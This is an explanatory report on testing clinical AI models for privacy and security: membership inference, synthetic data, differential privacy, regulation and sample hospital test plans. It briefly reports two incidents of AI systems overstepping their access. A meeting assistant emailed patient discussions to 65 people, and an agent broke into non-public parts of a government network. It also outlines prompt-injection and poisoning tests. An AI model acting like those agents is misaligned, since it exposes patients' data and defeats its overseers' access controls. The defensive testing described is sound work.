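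Yao and colleagues cite research that found diffusion models memorise training images more than GANs do. Van Breugel and colleagues found that membership attacks on image generators with large training sets were barely better than guessing. Both findings can be true because a generator can copy a few scans exactly while an attack on the average scan fails.

The closest-match comparison described for model inversion can find such copies. Comparing pixels is unreliable because a copied X-ray that is slightly shifted or mirrored will differ from the original almost everywhere. Comparing embeddings from an encoder trained on similar scans works better. Suppose a hospital generates 10,000 X-rays and finds the closest match for each among 5,000 training scans and 5,000 similar scans from other patients. If 90 of the 100 closest pairs include a training scan, the generator has probably memorised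 some patients' scans, even if only about half of all 10,000 pairs do. A radiologist can then check whether those closest pairs show the same person.

### When measured risk is low

Many releases probably pose little risk to most of the people in them. The randomly chosen Texas patients were almost fully protected, and attacks weaken as training sets grow. *Confidentiality and linked data* (2019), which covers official statistics, describes the risks from synthetic files released up to then as "relatively small". *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data* (2021) reports disclosure risks of 0.0% to 0.258% for four medical datasets.

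The 2021 figures come from DCR, so they have the weakness that Yao and colleagues exposed, although the 2021 paper also simulated membership and attribute attacks. Failed attacks can also be misleading. Van Breugel and colleagues mention a 2020 competition in which no team beat guessing on even half of the datasets. They argue that attacks of that period looked weak because most did not use a reference set, which outsiders can often obtain.

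It is also unclear how low a score has to be. Pilgram and colleagues found no consolidated standard for measuring privacy in synthetic data. Their panel agreed on ten of eleven recommendations. The exception was a proposed limit of 0.2 on the relative F1 score, which measures how much better a membership attack does than guessing. The panel agreed that it was uncertain about this figure.

A low F1 score does not rule out serious leakage. In a test with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, an attacker who calls everyone a member finds all the members and is right half the time, for an F1 score of 0.67. An attacker who correctly identifies 50 members, but can't classify anyone else and so names only those 50, scores just 0.10. A release could therefore stay far below the limit of 0.2 while exposing 50 patients with certainty.

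A hospital can use the relative F1 score to compare generators, but it also needs a limit on the number of highly exposed patients. It could require, for instance, that no patient's individual AUC exceed 0.8. The right limit depends on what an attacker could learn about a patient from knowing that they are in the training data. Pilgram and colleagues recommend testing for membership disclosure only where the attacker would learn something new from it.

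### Usefulness against privacy

Stadler and colleagues measured how much usefulness the Texas data lost. They trained classifiers to predict which of five risk-of-death categories a patient fell into, and tested them on real patients from the following year. The comparison included a conventional method, described by NHS England, that groups detailed categories, deletes rows with rare values and caps extreme numbers.

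| Data used to train the classifier | Accuracy with 1,000 records |
|---|---|
| Real | 72.2% |
| Conventional de-identification | 70.5% |
| Synthetic, from a Bayesian network | 68.0% |
| Synthetic, from a Bayesian network with differential privacy (epsilon of 10) | 62.0% |

With 5,000 records, the synthetic dataset made without differential privacy gave 68.9% accuracy, and the one made with it gave 68.4%. Differential privacy therefore lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point with the larger dataset, compared with six points with the smaller one.

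Conventional de-identification gave better accuracy but protected patients unevenly. Unusual patients whose rows it deleted had a privacy gain of at least 0.8, while the others had 0.3 or less under at least one attack. The Bayesian network protected those others better, but protected one patient less than deletion had. Stadler and colleagues conclude that synthetic data do not offer a better trade-off overall, and that conventional methods at least make it easier to predict who is protected.

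Differential privacy protects patients only if the software applies it to everything it reads from the real data. Stadler and colleagues tested two differentially private generators at an epsilon of 0.1, which should have kept every patient's privacy gain above 0.89. For two of the five unusual patients, the gain was below 0.1. The software had read the categories and the highest and lowest values directly from the real data, without differential privacy. A patient with the highest hospital bill therefore changed the range of bills in the synthetic data. After the researchers supplied the ranges and categories separately, most of the patients had the promised protection.

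The repair made the data less useful. Accommodation charges averaged $9,000 to $11,000 in the real records but more than $200,000 in synthetic data from the ordinary Bayesian network, which now used the same separate ranges. Suppose, for example, that the permitted range runs to $5 million and the generator divides it into ten equal bands. Nearly every patient would fall in the first band, and drawing values evenly within that band would produce an average of about $250,000. Narrower bands for low charges would help, and a hospital can choose them from published price lists without looking at its own patient records.

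Synthetic data generated with a small epsilon therefore still needs testing. Pilgram's panel agreed that epsilon is not an adequate measure of disclosure unless it is close to 0, and that testers should attack differentially private data in the same way as any other data. Differential privacy can also make synthetic images too poor to be useful. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment in which a differentially private GAN made 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. Even with an epsilon of 100, a very loose privacy setting, a classifier trained on the photographs was right less than 20% of the time.

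### What a release report should contain

Anyone deciding whether to release a synthetic dataset needs to be able to tell what the testers tried and which patients the results cover. A useful report gives:

- the generator and its settings, the number of real patients and released rows, and the source of the ranges and categories
- what someone would learn by discovering that a person was in the training data
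- what the testers assumed the attacker had, including any reference data, and whether their attack succeeded on an easy target, such as a generator deliberately overfitted to a few records
- the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, and the number of patients whose individual AUC exceeds the agreed limit
- for each sensitive attribute, the attacker's success for patients in the training data and for similar patients outside it
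- results for the file the hospital plans to release and for several others from the same generator, because a single file can be unusually safe or unsafe by chance
- accuracy on the tasks researchers will use the data for, compared with conventional de-identification

Pilgram's panel recommended testing all records rather than only those that look vulnerable. Yao and colleagues' results support this, because their method for choosing vulnerable records missed many that the full test found. Fitting a thousand generators for every patient is rarely feasible, but a hospital can fit a few hundred generators to random halves of its data and reuse them for all patients, as in the patient-level audit of diagnostic models.

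If the report shows that a few patients are exposed, the hospital can merge rare categories, release fewer rows or require researchers to sign an access agreement. It should rerun the tests after any change to the data, since a different generator or set of columns may expose different patients.

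## Training with differential privacy: what it guarantees and costs

Most of the privacy protections described so far weaken particular attacks. Differential privacy instead limits in advance how much any attacker can learn from one record, even with methods nobody has invented yet. The developer provides this limit by adding random noise during training, which usually makes the model less accurate.

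### The definition

Let D be a training dataset and D′ the same dataset with one record added or removed. A randomised training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets and every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probability of any result with a patient's record in the training data is at most e^ε times its probability without the record, plus a small allowance, δ. The same limit applies in the other direction. When δ is 0, researchers call the guarantee *pure* differential privacy. A smaller ε gives more protection. One record can change a probability by a factor of about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and almost 3,000 when ε is 8.

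A noisy count is the simplest example. A hospital wants to publish how many patients on a ward have HIV, and the true number is 10 with a certain patient and 9 without. For an ε of 1, it adds random noise that usually shifts the count by about 1. The published figure then has an 18% chance of being 11 or more if the patient is on the ward, and a 7% chance if not. Someone who sees an 11 has slightly more reason to suspect that the patient is there, but can't be at all sure.

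*Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025), a review of 74 medical studies, recommends a δ of at most 1/n for a dataset of n records. As a general rule, that limit is too high, because a program that published one randomly chosen patient's entire record would satisfy the definition of differential privacy with a δ of 1/n. Training with Gaussian noise does not fail in this way, but a δ well below 1/n is safer.

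### Private training step by step

The standard method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), modifies ordinary training as follows:

1. The program draws a random batch of records and computes a separate gradient for each one.
2. It caps the size of each gradient at a limit C by multiplying the gradient g by the smaller of 1 and C/‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length.
3. It adds up the capped gradients, adds bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of σ × C, divides by the batch size and updates the model.
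4. A *privacy accountant*, which is a calculation rather than a person, adds this step to the total ε spent so far. Training stops when the total reaches the agreed limit.

In a hypothetical batch for the sepsis model, four patients have gradients of −0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and −4.0. Ordinary training would average them to −1.15, nearly all of it from the fourth patient. With a cap of 1, the fourth gradient becomes −1.0 and the total is −1.6. If σ is 1 and the random noise is +0.4, the total becomes −1.2, which the program divides by 4 to get an average gradient of −0.3. Removing any one patient would change the total by at most 1, which is no more than the noise's standard deviation, so the result is weak evidence about who was in the batch.

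The noise is a large part of the total here because there are only four patients. In a batch of 1,000 it would matter much less, which is one reason private training works better on large datasets.

The simplest accounting method adds up the ε of every step, so 1,000 steps at 0.01 each would total 10. Modern methods give much smaller totals because the worst case is very unlikely to occur at every step.

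People can query the trained model as often as they like without weakening the guarantee. Training another model on the same patients' data does weaken it, so two models with an ε of 3 each give those patients a combined ε of up to 6. Trial runs to choose the training settings also add to this total, unless the developer does them on other data.

A test report can overstate privacy protection when the developer keeps a version of the model from partway through training. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained one model with a limit of 1 and found that the best version appeared when the run had used only 0.2. They point out that the guarantee is still that of the whole run, because they chose the version after the run had ended. A vendor who advertised the 0.2 would be overstating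 the protection.

### What epsilon means for an attacker

Because the definition compares training with a record to training without it, it directly limits how well a membership test can work. *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) gives the limit as

TPR ≤ the smaller of e^ε × FPR + δ and 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − FPR)

where TPR and FPR are again the true- and false-positive rates. The table applies it with a δ of 0. The last two columns use a related formula from *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) for how sure an attacker can become that a person was in the training data.

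| ε | Highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 20% | 95% | 17% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| 8 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 97% |

An ε of 1 therefore gives strong protection, while a pure guarantee with an ε of 8 rules out almost nothing. The likelihood ratio for Anna, the patient with the unusual scan, was about 140, which pure differential privacy with an ε below 4.9 would have made impossible.

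The definition also limits attribute inference and reconstruction. If an attacker guesses a patient's hidden diagnosis correctly 1% of the time when the patient's record is left out of the training data, including the record can raise that rate to at most 2.7% at an ε of 1.

### Why attacks often fail at a high epsilon

Measured attacks may fail against a model with an ε of 8, even though the guarantee would allow them to succeed. Part of the gap arises because a single pair of ε and δ is a crude summary of what the noise does. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2026) describes a more exact one. Under this version, detecting a record is at least as hard as deciding whether a single number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. The limit becomes

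TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ)

According to *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025), an ε of 1 with a δ of 1 in 100,000 corresponds to a μ of 0.27. At a 1% false-positive rate, an attacker could identify at most 2.0% of members. By the same conversion, an ε of 8 corresponds to a μ of about 1.7, and the attacker could identify at most about 26% of members, far below the 99.9% in the table. A hospital should therefore ask for both ε and the highest true-positive rate an attacker could achieve at a low false-positive rate, calculated from the actual noise.

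The rest of the gap arises because the guarantee covers the worst case. It holds even if the attacker knows every other record in the training data and sees every noisy update, and even for the most revealing possible dataset. Someone who can only query the finished model has much less information. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) explains that an attack gives a lower bound on the leak, whereas the guarantee gives an upper bound. If one attack on a model with an ε of 8 fails, a better one might still succeed.

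An attack that beats the limit shows that the guarantee is false, usually because of a mistake in the software. Suppose a developer claims a pure ε of 1, but a tester's attack correctly identifies 10% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. The true ε must be at least ln(10), or about 2.3, provided the tester ran enough trials to rule out luck.

Some developers instead limit the attacker's advantage, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. This can hide the risk to a few patients. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) shows that a maximum advantage of 0.10 still allows a true-positive rate of up to 10.1% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A tighter calculation, based on the noise in the paper's experiments, lowered that maximum true-positive rate to 0.92%.

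### Protecting records or protecting patients

How well an ε protects a patient depends on whether it applies to each record or to all of the patient's records together. If five of a patient's scans are in the training data and the guarantee has an ε of 1 per scan, each scan can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e, and all five can multiply it by up to e⁵, or about 148. The patient's ε is therefore 5. At a 1% false positive rate, this raises the limit on the attacker's success rate from 2.7% to 99%. With an ε of 1 per note, a patient with 14 notes in a language model's training data would have an ε of 14.

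Knolle and colleagues tested record-level protection on electrocardiograms (PTB-XL) and mammograms (EMBED), training 200 models at each of several values of ε. Membership attacks on patients became less successful as ε fell. In most tests, no patient's attack AUC exceeded the limit for a single record, even though many patients had contributed several records. At an ε of 1, however, the AUC for some patients did exceed it. The team expected this and recommends applying the guarantee to each patient rather than each record.

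Chance may explain some of these cases. With Gaussian noise, an ε of 1 and a δ of 1 in 100,000 allow an AUC of up to about 0.58. The AUC measured for a record has a standard error of about 0.04 when it is based on 100 models trained with the record and 100 trained without it. Taking each patient's highest score could also have inflated the results, because the EMBED patients averaged 18 or 19 mammograms each. The recommendation doesn't depend on how many cases were real, because a per-record guarantee still weakens when a patient contributes several records.

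To protect a patient's records as a whole, the program draws them together and caps their combined gradient. This requires reliable patient identifiers, which some datasets lack. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues protected single radiographs, partly because one of their five datasets did not identify patients. In their largest dataset, patients had an average of 3.6 radiographs, so an ε limit of 1 per radiograph means an ε of up to about 3.6 for a typical patient. A developer can also limit the number of records per patient, which is simpler but discards data.

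The value of ε also depends on what counts as a change to the training data. An ε of 1 for adding or removing a record can mean an ε of up to 2 for replacing one record with another, because a replacement is a removal plus an addition. Two vendors may therefore quote different figures for the same protection.

### What it costs in accuracy

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues provide the most detailed recent measurements. They used 591,884 chest radiographs from five collections in four countries, trained models to recognise four conditions and the absence of any finding, and varied the models' pretraining. The table gives the average AUC over the five collections. The last column shows how much private training lowered the AUC for whichever sex or age group did worst.

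| Earlier training | AUC without privacy | AUC with ε of at most 1 | Fall in the worst group's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.521 | 0.114 |
| Labelled everyday photographs | 0.846 | 0.668 | 0.177 |
| Unlabelled everyday photographs | 0.857 | 0.732 | 0.156 |
| Chest radiographs, with privacy | 0.844 | 0.772 | 0.093 |
| Chest radiographs, without privacy | 0.871 | 0.821 | 0.059 |

A model that has already learned to read chest radiographs needs smaller changes, so the noise disturbs it less. The most accurate private model first learned from 153,255 radiographs of other patients without any privacy guarantee. Its ε of at most 1 does not cover those patients, which is a serious gap in its protection. Protecting them as well, with an ε of about 8, lowered the AUC by a further 0.05.

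A drop of 0.05 in AUC can affect many patients. For the most accurate model, average sensitivity fell from 81.0% to 77.9% and specificity from 78.1% to 72.1%. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, 500 of whom have the condition, that would mean about 15 more missed cases and 570 more false alarms.

For the most accurate model, raising the limit from 1 to 9 gave up a great deal of protection for very little accuracy. Its average rose from 0.821 to 0.830, compared with 0.871 without differential privacy. Part of the remaining gap may come from other differences in training, since only the non-private runs used randomly flipped and rotated images.

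Training fewer parameters worked better, because the program adds noise to each one it trains. The team tried *low-rank adaptation*, which leaves the original network unchanged and trains small additions to it. This roughly halved the loss from private training, to 0.018 and 0.025, on the two collections where they tested it.

Performance can fall more on other kinds of data. In the mostly older studies that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed, a skin-image model's accuracy fell from 69.1% to 61.2% at an ε of 10 and to 43% at an ε of 3. An abdominal CT model's AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.993 at an ε of 8 and to 0.920 at an ε of 0.5.

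### Small and unusual groups

Private training can reduce accuracy particularly for small groups, because the cap limits each patient's influence on the model and the noise may obscure what remains. If the cap is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, a thousand similar patients in a batch can contribute as much as 1,000 to the total, but two patients with a rare disease can contribute at most 2.

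The evidence on patient groups is mixed, however. In the radiograph study, models usually performed worst on patients aged 70 and over, who were not a small group in most of the collections. For the most accurate model, differential privacy increased the difference in AUC between the best and worst age groups only from 0.039 to 0.044. For the model pre-trained on labelled photographs, the difference shrank slightly because performance fell sharply at all ages. A hospital should therefore check performance on the worst group as well as the difference between groups.

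*Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, the published version of the review, also describes a study in which the loss depended on the difficulty of the diagnosis rather than the size of the group. The loss was greatest for clinically complex and rare conditions. Few of the reviewed studies examined patient groups, and those that did mostly considered age and sex.

Differential privacy also does not necessarily equalise the risk of attack across demographic groups. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy for All*, tested decision trees on data that included Texas hospital discharges. Differential privacy changed the differences in attack success between groups, sometimes considerably and unpredictably, but did not eliminate them.

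### Optimists and sceptics

Knolle and colleagues expect private medical AI to improve health worldwide, citing research in which models with strong privacy guarantees performed almost as well as ordinary ones. The review is more cautious, finding that an ε near 1 often caused sharp losses in accuracy or stopped models from learning, while an ε near 10 usually preserved accuracy on well-structured imaging tasks.

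The two sides partly disagree about what counts as strong protection. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an ε of 5 to 10 as strong, although a pure guarantee at that level lets an attacker become almost certain about a patient. Their description is easier to defend if the hospital calculates the limit from the actual noise and the known attacks also fail. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* calls the acceptable level of risk "a matter of policy".

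The optimistic view seems right for a common imaging task with tens of thousands of scans and a model already trained on that type of image. It is much less convincing for a small group of patients with one disease. In the radiograph study, among models first trained on labelled photographs, the collection with only 12,000 training images had the largest drop in AUC, from 0.885 to 0.594. Membership in a small, disease-specific dataset also reveals the most about a patient, so the hospitals with the strongest reason to use differential privacy may lose the most accuracy. Protecting whole patients instead of single radiographs would probably reduce accuracy further.

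### What it does not protect against

Differential privacy does not stop an attacker from learning facts about people in general, such as the link between genes and warfarin dose, because a model can learn them with or without any one patient's record.

The guarantee also covers only what the private training program releases. It does not protect the original records in the hospital's database, which are as easy to steal as before. Nor does it cover compressed scans that a dishonest researcher hides in a model's file, because they did not pass through the program.

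Adversarial inputs are a separate problem, because the attacker alters a new patient's scan after training. A privately trained model needs the same robustness tests as any other.

Differential privacy gives some protection against poisoning because it limits the effect of any single record. The limit weakens quickly as the attacker adds records. With an ε of 0.01, which is far stricter than in any of the studies above, 250 poisoned records could still make a harmful result up to e^2.5, or about 12, times as likely. With an ε of 1, the factor would be e^250, which is too large to set any practical limit.

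## Choosing which tests to require of a clinical model

Few hospitals can run every test described so far on every model they use. Which tests to require depends mostly on who could attack the model and what they would gain, and partly on the law.

### Have such attacks happened?

Public reports of these attacks on clinical models in use are hard to find. Pal and colleagues still described malicious adversarial inputs as theoretical in 2026, and Abtahi and colleagues had no known attack to base their poisoning estimates on.

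Lists of AI incidents can present laboratory findings as harm that has already occurred. The patient-level audit by Knolle and colleagues was a laboratory study, but OECD's *Medical AI Models Expose Privacy Risks for Vulnerable Patients*, an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, classes it as an incident in which the harm is "realized, not just potential". The OECD says that such entries do not represent its official views.

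Some real incidents involving AI and health data were of other kinds, and *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes two. In Ontario in 2024, an AI meeting assistant joined a doctors' meeting through an old calendar invitation, transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, some of whom had left the hospital. In 2026, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an OpenAI agent researching health spending in Australia broke into non-public parts of a government network. In both cases the software reached information it should not have had, so stricter access controls would have helped more than a membership test.

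The lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody attacks clinical models. If 20 attacks took place and each had a 5% chance of being discovered and reported, the chance of no reports at all would be 36%. If each had a 50% chance, it would be about one in a million. The lack of reports is therefore fairly reassuring about attacks with obvious results, such as a model that suddenly misses most pneumonias. It is very weak evidence that nobody runs membership inference on a downloaded model, because that leaves no trace at the hospital.

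### What the rules ask for

HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), the proposed revision of the Security Rule, contains the most direct US statement on AI. HHS writes that HIPAA protects patient information in the AI training data and prediction models that a regulated organisation maintains for its health-care functions. The organisation's risk analysis must consider how much patient data an AI tool can access, who receives the data and who sees the output. These passages interpret the existing rule, so a hospital has no reason to wait for the revision to act on them.

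The revision would require a written inventory of technology, which HHS would expect to include AI software trained on patient data. An inventory would be useful even without a legal duty, because a hospital can't test a model it doesn't know about. Bettelheim reports a survey of 250 health-care security and AI officials, commissioned by the security company Imprivata, in which 72% said people deploy AI tools or agents without formal IT approval. The revision would also require penetration tests of information systems, but a tester who looks only for ways to break in will not measure what a model reveals to its legitimate users.

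McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the previous target was May 2026 and that the government now lists the revision as a "long-term action". Organisations would have to comply 240 days after publication, in early 2028 at the soonest.

The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends what security information manufacturers should give the agency before they sell a device. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the February 2026 edition as a minor update to match new quality-management rules. A separate FDA draft from January 2025 covers AI and includes data poisoning and model inversion among the threats it names, according to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*. In October 2026, the security company Blue Goat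 Cyber still described it as a draft whose proposals are not current requirements, but a hospital can ask a manufacturer whether its submission dealt with those threats. Manufacturers have another reason to answer because state attorneys general are paying more attention to the use of health data to train AI, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*.

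Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closer to a list of tests. It requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. It also requires, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

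In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, considered when a model itself counts as personal data. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract the data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, taking into account all the means they might reasonably use. The board treats resistance to membership inference, inversion and similar attacks as relevant evidence, so a developer who calls a clinical model anonymous in Europe needs test results to support the claim.

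NIST's taxonomy of attacks is voluntary. It is useful here mainly because a contract can cite its definitions, so that the hospital and the vendor mean the same thing when the vendor promises to test for "poisoning". None of these documents sets a maximum acceptable attack success rate, so the hospital and the vendor have to agree on one, preferably before anyone sees the results.

### Sector guidance and contract dates

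The Health Sector Coordinating Council (HSCC), a US industry body, has published two relevant guides. TechTarget's *New HSCC guidance confronts AI cyber risk, champions governance* describes an 87-page guide in which the HSCC asks organisations to watch for evasion, inversion, leakage and poisoning from a model's design to its retirement. The HSCC also recommends a committee that includes doctors, security staff, lawyers and patient advocates. The guide covers ordinary prediction models as well as generative AI and autonomous agents, according to EIN Presswire's *Guide issued for healthcare organizations on cyber governance frameworks for secure AI*.

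The other guide deals with suppliers. TechTarget's *New HSCC guidance tackles third-party AI risk* reports that the guide warns of contracts that shift risk to the hospital and of vendors not reporting problems with training-data leakage and synthetic data. The guide offers sample contract language on data ownership, AI training and performance, and suggests adding AI clauses to business associate agreements.

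Hospitals will have to reopen those agreements anyway. HHS published a new HIPAA Privacy Rule in November 2026, and National Law Review reports that organisations must amend most existing agreements in writing by January 18, 2028 at the latest. An agreement modified between mid-January and mid-July 2027 loses this extra time. A hospital that wants AI clauses during those months could put them in the purchase contract instead.

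The Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit group, plans to release cybersecurity playbooks at the end of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition for Health AI Mounts Effort Against Cyberattacks* (2026). The playbooks concern attackers who use powerful general-purpose models to steal records and spread ransomware, so they probably won't help much in choosing tests for an X-ray classifier.

### A purchased X-ray classifier

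The next three systems are invented, and so are their pass marks, which a hospital should adjust to the harm at stake.

A hospital sends chest X-rays to a vendor's server and gets back a pneumonia score for each one. A radiologist reads every X-ray before seeing the score. The vendor trained the model on 200,000 X-rays of general patients from other hospitals.

The attackers to plan for are someone who can alter files on their way to the vendor and someone who poisoned the vendor's training data. Membership inference matters less here because it would reveal only that a person once had a chest X-ray, and this hospital's patients are not in the training data. It would matter more if the vendor trained its next version on the X-rays the hospital sends.

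| Test | Pass criterion | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the hospital's own X-rays, by scanner and patient group | Sensitivity at most 5 percentage points below the vendor's figure, on at least 300 X-rays with pneumonia | Hospital |
| Changing one pixel in a signed file before it reaches the model | The system rejects all 100 altered files | Hospital |
| Trigger search | The search finds a harmless trigger in a deliberately poisoned copy, and none in the product | Vendor |
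| Patient-level membership audit | At most 1 in 1,000 patients has an individual AUC above 0.8 | Vendor |
| PGD attack at several perturbation sizes | None while a radiologist reads every X-ray first; the vendor reports accuracy at each size | Vendor |

The first limit is 5 points because chance alone can move a sensitivity of 90% by 3 or 4 points when there are 300 positive X-rays. For a patient group with only 50 positive X-rays, chance can move it by about 8 points, so the hospital needs a wider limit or more X-rays.

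The vendor has to run the last three tests because it holds the training data and the weights, but it also wants to pass them. The hospital should therefore either insist on an outside tester or ask for the full reports, including what the testers assumed the attacker had and whether the attack worked on an easy target.

Software licences can forbid security testing, so the contract should expressly allow it. The contract should also bar the vendor from training on the hospital's X-rays without written agreement. The hospital needs notice before each new version and enough time with both versions to repeat its own tests.

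### A language model fine-tuned on a hospital's notes

Another hospital fine-tunes an openly available language model on the notes of 40,000 patients, and 2,000 staff use it to draft discharge summaries.

The main threat is a curious employee. Opening a neighbour's chart leaves an entry in the audit log, but typing the neighbour's name and appointment date into the model may not, unless the hospital logs prompts. The hospital also has to consider anyone who obtains the model's weights, and anyone who can hide instructions in a document the model reads, such as a referral letter.

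| Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Extraction with appointment details, output filters off | No revealing passage unique to one patient's notes, in outputs for 3,000 patients |
| Recovery of planted random sequences | None of 100 sequences repeated as often as a typical copied note; success with one repeated 1,000 times |
| Harmless instructions hidden in 100 documents | The system takes no action without a clinician's approval |

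If the attack finds nothing in 300 randomly chosen patients, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 400 of the 40,000. Finding nothing in 3,000 lowers that limit to about 40 patients. A program can search most of the output, so the larger test mainly requires more computing time. The hospital should test patients with HIV and other sensitive diagnoses separately, because a random sample will contain few of them.

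The hospital has to run these tests itself, or give an outside tester access under a business associate agreement, because the tests require the original notes. If the model fails the extraction test, the hospital can retrain it with less copied text, fewer training passes or differential privacy. Removing the free-text box is simpler, though it doesn't protect against someone who has stolen the model's weights. If the software builds each prompt from the chart a clinician has already opened, an employee can't ask about a neighbour without first opening the neighbour's chart, which leaves a trace in the audit log.

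The contract with the company that hosts the model should treat the fine-tuned weights as patient data. It should bar the company from copying them or using them for other customers, and require it to delete them when the contract ends and confirm the deletion in writing. The supplier of the original model should say what the model was trained on, if it knows, and report any backdoor discovered later.

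### A joint model with a synthetic data release

Three general hospitals with 20,000 patients each and a cancer centre with 900 patients jointly train a readmission model. They also plan to give outside researchers 50,000 synthetic records based on all their patients.

The cancer centre's patients need the most protection. Its updates come from few records, and anyone known to have been its patient probably has cancer. An attacker who learns only that someone was in the combined data learns much less, because the centre supplied just 1.5% of the patients. The partners should therefore omit the hospital's name from the synthetic records, and any code or clinic that only the cancer centre uses.

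| Attacker | Test | Pass criterion | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner or server operator who reads updates | Reconstruction from a simulated cancer centre, using public records | The closest matches come from its training records no more often than from similar records; the attack succeeds on a single record | Neutral tester |
| Partner who sends harmful updates | Rehearsal with a harmless trigger | The trigger changes at most 5% of answers, and robust averaging costs the cancer centre at most 2 points of accuracy | All four hospitals |
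| Researcher with the synthetic file | Membership and attribute inference | No patient has an individual AUC above 0.8, and attribute guesses are at most 2 points better for patients in the training data | Team that fits the generator |
| Partner with the file and the joint model | Membership inference using both | The same AUC limit | Team that fits the generator |

The last row is easy to forget because different teams often work on the model and the synthetic data. Each may pass when tested alone, yet the two together may reveal more than either does separately.

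Four partners are too few to check updates safely by comparing groups, because a group of two would expose each hospital's update to the other. A trusted outside organisation could check the updates instead, but the reconstruction test should then assume that an attacker breaks into that organisation.

The consortium agreement should name who may see individual updates, require all four hospitals to take part in every round and say who can suspend a member. It should also give each hospital a veto over releasing the synthetic data, because nobody can recall the file once it is out. Researchers who receive it should agree in writing not to try to identify patients or test whether particular people were in the training data. This won't stop a determined attacker, but it makes clear that such an attempt is a breach of contract.

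### Audits by AI agents

Many hospitals have nobody who can write these tests. The July 2026 paper *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* examined whether an AI agent could write them. Each agent received a trained model, patient data and instructions with an outline of each attack, and had to write the code, run it and report the results.

Three agents audited six models three times each, for 54 runs. The models predicted either breast cancer or death in intensive care. The agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 of their runs correctly, while the one based on the older GPT-4o completed 11. Of its seven failed runs, five stopped without producing a report, one submitted an empty file, and one measured everything correctly but added up the score wrongly. The 54 runs cost about $47 in total, and the fastest agent took about 25 minutes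 to audit all six models.

However, the agents followed instructions and did not have to decide which attacks mattered. Reference results were available to check their answers, but a hospital auditing its own model would not have these. All six models were simple types, unlike the deep networks used to read scans, and the audit did not test for poisoning.

The scoring scheme is a larger problem. It comes from another paper by the same author, which independent reviewers had not yet assessed. It adds four results into one score out of 100, and two of the audited models show what that conceals:

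| Part of the score, from 0 (worst) to 1 | Weight | Breast cancer model | Intensive care model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to FGSM | 35% | 0.004 | 0.767 |
| Resistance to membership inference | 25% | 0.991 | 0.965 |
| Calibration (whether predicted risks match actual rates) | 20% | 0.622 | 0.000 |
| Steps needed to change the answer | 20% | 0.974 | 0.232 |
| Total out of 100 | | 56.84 | 55.60 |

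The totals are almost equal, but the first model failed on altered inputs and the second gave badly wrong probabilities. These faults need different fixes, and the second, poor calibration, isn't a security problem. A model that revealed every patient in its training data but did perfectly on everything else would score 75, which the scheme labels "conditional" rather than "not recommended".

The membership score is an average, so it also hides exposed patients. If the attack is always right about 1% of people and no better than chance for the rest, the model still scores 0.99.

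Perfect scores need checking too. Two models scored 1.0 for resistance to FGSM, but the attack used a simpler substitute model to find its perturbations. According to the paper itself, those perturbations may have been ineffective because the substitute was a poor guide to the models being tested.

An agent could still save a hospital a lot of work by writing and running the tests in the tables above. A person should choose the tests and pass marks, check that each attack works on an easy target, and read each result separately instead of combining them into a total.

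### Logging and withdrawing a model

A hospital can investigate a suspected attack only if it kept the right records. For each query, the log should contain the account, the time, the model version, the output and a hash of the input. For a language model, the log should also contain the prompt and any retrieved documents. These logs contain patient data, so they need the same protection as clinical notes. The Security Rule requires organisations to keep the written record of a risk analysis for at least six years, and test reports that support the analysis should be kept with it.

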